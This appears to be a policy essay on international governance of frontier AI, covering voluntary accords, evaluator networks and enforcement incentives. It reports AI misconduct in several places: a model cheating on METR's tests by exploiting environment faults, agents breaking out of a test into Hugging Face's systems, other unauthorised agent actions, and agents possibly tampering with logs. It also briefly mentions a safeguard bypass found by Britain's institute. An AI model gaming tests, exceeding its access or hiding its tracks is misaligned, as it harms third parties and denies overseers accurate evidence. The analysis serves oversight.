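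| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are therefore supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how a developer works. But because the accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, a company can also pick one that will interpret the forthcoming standards leniently. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date, though the White House could embarrass a company that did.

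The commitments hardly go beyond what some developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access. The change was greater for Meta, whose main policy statement had not mentioned external audits.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this commitment could be the most important part of the accord if it protects the signatories from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver so that developers could discuss slowing down. Somebody has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement. A friendly White House can discourage federal prosecutors from bringing a similar case, but it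 cannot by itself stop a private lawsuit. The companies also have no supervisor like the one that protected the stock exchange in 1975.

The accord allows for its steps to become law later. If they did, the internal teams, auditors and board committees would already be at work, which is a practical advantage over starting with a new agency.

### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The first signatories were 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. By mid-October more than 30 countries had joined.

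The leaders asked developers for mandatory tests before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

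Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons because those countries accepted inspections in binding agreements. Stubb also preferred something like the IAEA but left its form open, partly to avoid alienating governments that distrust the UN, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported. He hoped the United States and China would join later.

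The openness helped attract signatures but postponed the hard decisions. The call sets no capability thresholds and does not settle who would verify a developer's claims, who would pay, or what would happen if a threshold were crossed and a government refused to act. Trager and colleagues proposed a trade ban for such a refusal. Under the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, governments would at least have to meet, which could be useful in an emergency even without a penalty.

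In November, some of the same governments tried including companies. Canada, Finland, Norway, France, Bahrain and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems when something went seriously wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Cohere had objected in September to rules written by its larger competitors, so its signature suggests that it objects more to being left out of the drafting than to independent testing.

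Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would outline his ideas at the group's meeting in Florida in December. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a general agreement may be harder to reach but would be more valuable. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the king also presented AI executives with principles on 4 December. The industry helped to write them, and they are not intended to shape future regulation. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, was their best-known supporter in the industry.

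### A network of national evaluators

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call's demands for testing but doubts that the world needs a new central institution. He points out that a few companies hold most of the expertise, computing power and access to advanced models, so governments may have to rely on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He proposes building up independent evaluators in many countries and connecting them.

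One proposed precedent for overseeing frontier AI is the response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. An emergency response centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a global authority. Other countries, industries and networks set up their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began helping them share information. A team close to a problem could deal with it and warn the others.

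Komaitis wants the results of AI tests in London and Nairobi to be comparable. A Kenyan researcher might find that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, a failure that a tester in California could easily miss. The network would need common standards for testing and security, trusted channels for sensitive findings, accreditation for evaluators, and controlled access to models.

Governments have already built part of what has been proposed. In November 2024, nine countries, including Kenya, and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Members have since run more joint tests, including some on AI agents. In December 2025, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced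 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its testing work more closely than the original name did.

Getting institutes to use comparable methods is a hard coordination problem, but each has a reason to adopt the common method because it can then learn more from the others' results. Institutes also need access to the models, and developers may not share their interest in testing. A response team in 1990 could examine an infected computer because the owner wanted it repaired. An AI developer may not want an outsider to find a fault a week before a launch, and it can refuse access. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet. Kenya could train excellent evaluators and still not get access to unreleased models.

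Some developers have voluntarily given evaluators early access to their models. Britain's institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a way around its safeguards and published the result. Another evaluator, METR, spent a month with unreleased models from four developers. But a developer could refuse access or give its model only to the most lenient institute. If it released a model despite a bad result, the network of institutes could only publish its findings.

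A network without powers could still help governments that have them. If the European Commission's experts used the same methods as the institute in Nairobi, they could repeat a Kenyan test within days, and Kenya would not need its own power over the developer. Komaitis's design would then work only if a few governments with large markets were willing to act on evidence from abroad.

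## Which conditions frontier AI meets and where the comparison fails

Six conditions help explain why companies and states followed common rules in some cases and ignored them in others. One is a control point that lets an organization enforce the rules. For example, ICANN can end a registrar's accreditation, and a browser maker can stop accepting a certificate authority's certificates. A Kenyan evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in a frontier model can publish the finding, but someone else has to make the developer fix the fault.

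| | ICANN | ITU (radio) | ISO management standards | Web certificates | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from joining** | High: a name outside the common root reaches hardly anyone | High for most users, who want protected frequencies | Moderate: some customers ask for a certificate | High: visitors see no warning | High for agent protocols, low for limits on models |
| **Control point** | Root zone | Frequency register, though the Board cannot use it against every breach | None | Browsers' lists of trusted authorities | No single one; chips, cloud services and large markets are candidates |
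| **Breaches that others can see** | Unpaid fees yes, poor handling of abuse less so | Usually, by direction-finding | Only in records that auditors read | Yes, since public logs began | Often not, because developers train and test in private |
| **Agreed test** | Yes for technical changes | Yes for interference | Yes for procedures, not for results | Yes for control of a domain | Not for most dangerous capabilities |
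| **Narrow task** | Yes | Yes | Yes within each standard | Yes | Only if divided into parts |
| **Consent of powerful states** | Mostly | Mostly, but Russia jams anyway | Yes, since the standards are voluntary | Mostly, though the EU limits browsers' discretion | Not for a global regulator |

A body can succeed without meeting all six conditions. ISO has no control point, but companies adopt its management standards, partly because each company sets its own targets. The ITU does well on most conditions but still can't stop Russia's jamming. The other conditions matter more when a member has more to gain by breaking a rule.

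Mok and Bekele, who argued about ICANN in CircleID, agreed that its mandate never included governing content, data or cybersecurity. "Governing AI" can cover all three and much else. Frontier AI looks easier to govern if the work of governing it is divided into separate tasks, because developers gain much more from not complying with some than with others.

### What makes a member comply

A member that cares only about money complies when

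*d* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that somebody detects a breach, *L* is what the member then loses, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule. *L* includes lost customers as well as fines, so it is broader than the penalty *F* in the broadcasters' example.

Suppose a certificate authority could save $2 million a year by skipping its checks on who controls a domain. Suppose also that researchers who read the public logs have a 50% chance of noticing, and that removal from the main browsers would cost the authority $40 million. Its expected loss would be $20 million, ten times the gain. It would still have reason to comply if the chance of detection were 6%.

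Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing its model early. Outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, in which case the developer would lose $500 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss is only $100 million, so skipping the tests pays. To change that, a regulator could raise the chance of detection above 60% or raise the loss above $1.5 billion. Smaller increases in both could also work. For example, a 40% chance of losing $800 million gives an expected loss of $320 million, slightly more than the developer would gain.

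The formula leaves out one reason for caution. If skipping the tests leads to an accident, the developer bears part of the damage even if no one learns what it skipped. But others bear the rest, and the developer may think an accident unlikely.

In the United States, *L* still depends heavily on publicity and lawsuits. *United States*, Tam's November 2026 review of American rules, describes the federal measures as largely voluntary. Bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before deployment, but none had become law. Some states have gone further, including Illinois, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

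### Sorting the tasks

Völkerrechtsblog argues for a treaty organisation on the grounds that AI governance is a collective-action problem. That term covers both cooperation and coordination problems, and a treaty organisation would be a cumbersome way to solve coordination problems.

Agent protocols are a coordination problem, which is why MCP could spread quickly without an official body behind it. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, the Internet marketer Chris McElroy asked whether technical governance was relevant if OpenAI, Google and Meta did not need common standards to function. Their agents do need common standards, although their models don't.

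The best precedent for agent protocols is TCP/IP. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that people around the world came to trust the Internet because no single company or government controlled TCP/IP. This is truer of the protocol's later years than of its beginnings under the US Defense Department. MCP also began under one company's control, and the main question now is whether its founders will share that control as more people depend on it.

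Identifying agents is partly a coordination problem too. Shops, banks and software companies gain if they can read the same credentials. But fraudsters gain by hiding who runs their agents, so someone must check the credentials and turn away agents without them. Web certificates are the closest precedent, because browsers do both. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential that the owner can revoke. Its author co-founded a security company that could profit from demand for such measures, but browser makers shortened the life of web certificates for reasons similar to the article's.

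A common format for incident reports would help everyone who investigates accidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. ISO or the ITU could publish such a format. Whether to report an incident is a separate problem. In October 2026, three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

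Filing an incident report is a cooperation problem, because a developer that admits a failure looks worse than a competitor that stays silent. Suppose admitting an incident costs $15 million in bad publicity, while concealing it carries a 25% chance of a $40 million loss, or $10 million on average. The developer conceals it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. If such an arrangement cut the cost of admitting the incident in this hypothetical to $5 million, reporting would be cheaper than concealment.

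Agreeing on evaluation methods is mainly a coordination problem among evaluators. Faveri and colleagues list early agreement on definitions and measurement among their lessons from other industries. The network of national safety institutes is a better precedent than ISO because its members run the tests themselves and can revise a method when it fails.

The helmet standard can publish its drop test because designing a helmet to pass it produces a better helmet. But an AI developer that trains its model on published test questions may only get a better score, so evaluators have to agree on a method while keeping some of the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers.

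The security of model weights is a cooperation problem, though a milder one, because developers already want to protect their most valuable property. Suppose, again with invented figures, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model. The theft would cost the developer $5 billion, and criminals using the model would cost everyone else $20 billion. A security system that prevented the theft would be worth $100 million a year to the developer and $500 million to society. If it cost $200 million a year, the developer would not buy it voluntarily. DigiNotar had the same incentive to spend too little, since much of the harm from its break-in fell on Gmail users in Iran.

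ICANN's key ceremonies show how to stop a single dishonest employee from using a secret. The public certificate logs are harder to adapt to AI. A forger has to show a false certificate to a browser, which can check whether it is in the logs, but a thief can run a stolen model on private machines without anyone else seeing it. Even excellent security may not protect the ideas behind a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study of the wartime atomic bomb project by Toby Ord, who concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

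A limit on capabilities might forbid a developer to release a model that can help design a biological weapon. This is a cooperation problem, since a developer that ignores the limit saves money on safeguards and can offer customers a less restricted product. The nearest precedent is the limit on broadcasters' transmission power, but that limit works because listeners can hear the interference when a station exceeds it. A breach of a capability limit would probably be harder to notice. Developers do have some agreement on what to limit. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all the frameworks METR studied for its first edition set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

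Governments' interests differ from one capability to another. No government gains from a public chatbot that helps terrorists make a virus, so governments could probably agree to forbid such chatbots. But many governments want hacking tools for their own spies and armies, so they would be more tempted to cheat on limits on these tools.

Slowing the pace of development is the hardest task. Suppose two developers agree to slow down and have the same payoffs as the broadcasters. Each gets 3 a month if both comply and 1 if both race, while one that races alone gets 4. A developer that can hide its racing for *k* months gets 4 a month until it is discovered and 1 a month afterward. If next month's payoff is worth a fraction δ of this month's, racing is worth (4 − 3δ^k)/(1 − δ) and complying is worth 3/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore at least as good only if δ^k is at least one third.

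For cooperation to last, δ has to be only one third if the other side notices a violation within a month, as with the two radio stations. If a developer can hide a training run for a year, δ has to be at least 0.91. A company that expects to compete for decades easily meets even that condition. But a developer that sees a 10% chance each month of someone winning the race for good will value next month's payoff at no more than 0.9 of this month's, so it will race if it can hide a run for a year. None of the three bodies has had to restrain members who believed the competition might soon end, and arms control is a closer precedent for that problem.

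In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a similar division. He would leave evaluation methods, incident formats and documentation to voluntary cooperation, because it is expensive when everyone does these things differently. Binding international rules would apply only to the most powerful systems and cover only loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse. His precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks large enough to endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators.

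### No root, and no wish for one

Mok argues in CircleID that ICANN could exist and collect fees because every domain name has to be unique. People in the early years wanted "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI".

A second DNS root could send messages astray, but if France built its own language model, everyone else's models would still work. Mok points out that people associate Internet sovereignty with shutdowns and fragmentation, while most countries regard AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures. Governments therefore also have a reason to avoid depending on a common system.

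His argument rules out copying ICANN, but products can have common rules without being unique. Countries have their own airlines, yet nearly all countries have adopted the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. A state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation, and Völkerrechtsblog credits this openness, rather than sanctions, with making states comply. Pressure from the United States, which restricts airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet the standards, probably also helped.

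The desire for sovereign AI also has several aims, which Stauffacher separates into control over data centres, the ability to train frontier models at home, and the right to set national rules. A country can have its own data centres and still accept international safety limits. A country trying to catch up with the leading developers has more reason to refuse such limits, because they could keep it behind.

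### Secrets and unsettled tests

The researchers who built the early Internet shared their designs because their networks had to connect. Frontier developers compete to sell similar products, and details of how they train a model can help a competitor. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Outside testing of frontier models also risks exposing sensitive information.

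In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

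METR's evaluation also produced three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
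|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate of the model's time horizon is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the estimates robust. If a law had required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, the same test runs could have placed this model above or below the threshold. Evaluators had to decide whether the model was cheating, a judgment inspectors don't have to make when they measure a radio transmitter.

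METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks, based on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research. An experienced evaluator can therefore give useful advice without a precise measurement, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer needs a result it can defend when the developer disputes it.

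Agreement on a number would also leave some questions open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" and "frontier" mean and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public classification of these choices and a requirement that developers disclose theirs, without prescribing which to make. Disclosure would reveal the choices behind a model, roughly as publishing the 99% and 80% thresholds would for the two chatbots certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

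### Slow standards and fast models

International agreements tend to take longer as more countries join. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Frontier AI also meets two conditions that Cihon and colleagues say make agreement on a new technology especially difficult: a few states have much more at stake than the others, and companies know much more than governments.

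The leading model can change within weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared the same month. If the lead changed every eight weeks, it would change 19 times during a 36-month ISO project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reported that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. The institute plans to help establish best practice first, which could inform formal standards later.

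The ITU is also slow, but its delays do less harm. Transmitters need a licence, so a company with a new use for radio often has to wait for the rules to change. An AI developer can usually release a new kind of model before any rule about it exists, so slow rule-making leaves the model in use without such a rule for longer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) warns that premature rules can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report supports California's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. This produces information sooner than a full standard would, but it relies on officials who can tell when a company's evidence is weak.

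### What powerful states will accept

The Internet's institutions developed in unusually favourable conditions. CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* describes a growing belief in the 1990s that globalisation would benefit everyone, and argues that rivalry between the great powers has since returned. The United States could also be generous with the Internet because it largely controlled it. Tech Policy Press' *Internet Protocols Power and the Rebirth of the Border* says the supposedly borderless Internet depended on American dominance, since much of its infrastructure was on American soil and under American law.

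The US government has less control over AI than it had over the early internet, although most of the leading developers are based in the US. According to Pyzyk's *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (2026), the government played no meaningful part in building today's commercial frontier systems. It therefore can't make every developer switch to a new rule by threatening to withdraw research funds, as the Defense Department did with TCP/IP. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House's science adviser repeated the government's opposition to international control: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

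Developers' home governments matter most because they can compel access to a model or protect a company that refuses it. Negotiators can make a treaty more attractive to these governments by asking less of them. Cihon and colleagues say this happened with the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which they regard as significantly watered down. The United States joined the agreement but later withdrew.

Nuclear history suggests that rivals can accept limits once they see a common danger. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed that an international organisation take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one explanation Hatz reports, the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting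 the bomb. The United States and China would need a similar understanding before accepting limits on their own AI developers.

Stauffacher expects most states without frontier developers to reject binding rules that appear to reserve the technology for those who already have it, unless the same agreement gives these states access to computing power and open models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, but many poorer countries think the nuclear powers did not keep it.

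Agreement on the coordination tasks is still possible. A government that rejects "global governance" can let its companies use a common agent protocol or a common format for reporting incidents without giving anyone power over those companies.

### Few developers, many chips

Supporters of stronger rules can reply that frontier AI is easier to supervise than most industries. According to Stauffacher, only a handful of organisations, concentrated in the United States, China and Europe, have the energy, chips, data, staff and money to build frontier models. An inspector could visit all of them in a year, which nobody could do with the hundreds of thousands of organisations certified to ISO standards. Developers also know who their competitors are and can watch one another.

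Having only a few developers doesn't guarantee restraint. A model Hatz describes suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A regulator may also hesitate to punish one of a few companies on which many customers depend, as browser makers hesitated to punish Comodo.

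Chips and cloud services are the most promising substitutes for a root zone. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Several proposals that Hatz reviewed treat these chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Under one proposal, "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

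Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government have computing providers check their customers' identities, much as banks do. A provider that knew who was renting 50,000 chips could ask whether the customer had met its safety obligations before letting the training run begin.

Cloud access is a better control point than chip sales, because a provider can withdraw it at any time, while a government that sells chips or lets others sell them loses most of its power over them after delivery. But Google both builds frontier models and rents out computing power, so it would be checking its competitors. Nobody could cut off Google's own data centres in the same way, so a government would have to supervise those directly.

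Better training methods also weaken both control points. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that efficiency gains steadily reduce the hardware needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 computing operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a rule covering only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would no longer apply to it. Stauffacher suggests combining a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations with evidence of what the model can do, and regularly reviewing both.

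Controlling chips is even less useful against models whose weights are already public. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on McElroy's article in CircleID, pointed out that people can copy such models, retrain them and run them wherever they like. He claimed that existing open models could perform a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary graphics card. This is compatible with the case for controlling chips, which concerns the next frontier model. But a regulator would have to act before the weights are released, and the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as one of the gaps in current rules.

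Using chips as a sanction also has a political drawback, because the more often a supplier uses its control, the sooner its customers will look for alternatives. ICANN's refusal to cut off Russia helped keep other governments on the common root. Governments that fear losing access to American chips or data centres have a reason to build their own, and war can strengthen that reason. Stauffacher describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 that interrupted banking and transport in countries with no part in the conflict.

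### When one company's agents harm others

Incidents in 2026 weakened the objection that the harm from careless AI development is mostly hypothetical and so gives other companies little reason to demand rules. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article estimates the true number at over 80. California gave the same figure when it sued OpenAI in November, but it counted only OpenAI's incidents, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

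Tests by the AI Security Institute in July had a similar result on a smaller scale. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed Internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary products would do this.

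These incidents make AI look more like radio, where a station that breaks the rules interferes with another and gives it a reason to complain. But listeners hear radio interference immediately, while AI breaches can take months to be disclosed or confirmed. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents broke into a government system, according to TechRadar, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its model Gemini. GovAI notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It recommends that reporting also cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use.

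An AI agent may tamper with the logs on its developer's machines, but it usually has less control over the logs of a company it attacks. If victims kept their logs and shared them in a common format, investigators could discover breaches that a developer had missed or concealed. They would still miss secret training runs and other breaches that had not yet harmed anyone outside the developer.

Victims also have no way to retaliate in kind. Hugging Face could not send agents into OpenAI's systems in response, the way a broadcaster can turn up its power against interference. It has to rely on courts, governments and customers. California's lawsuit is one attempt to make a developer pay for harm to others, and its outcome will affect how much developers expect to lose in the next incident.

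Public pressure has already increased the chance of detection at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine safeguards around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. But it decides how much access the evaluators get, and could reduce it once public attention fades.
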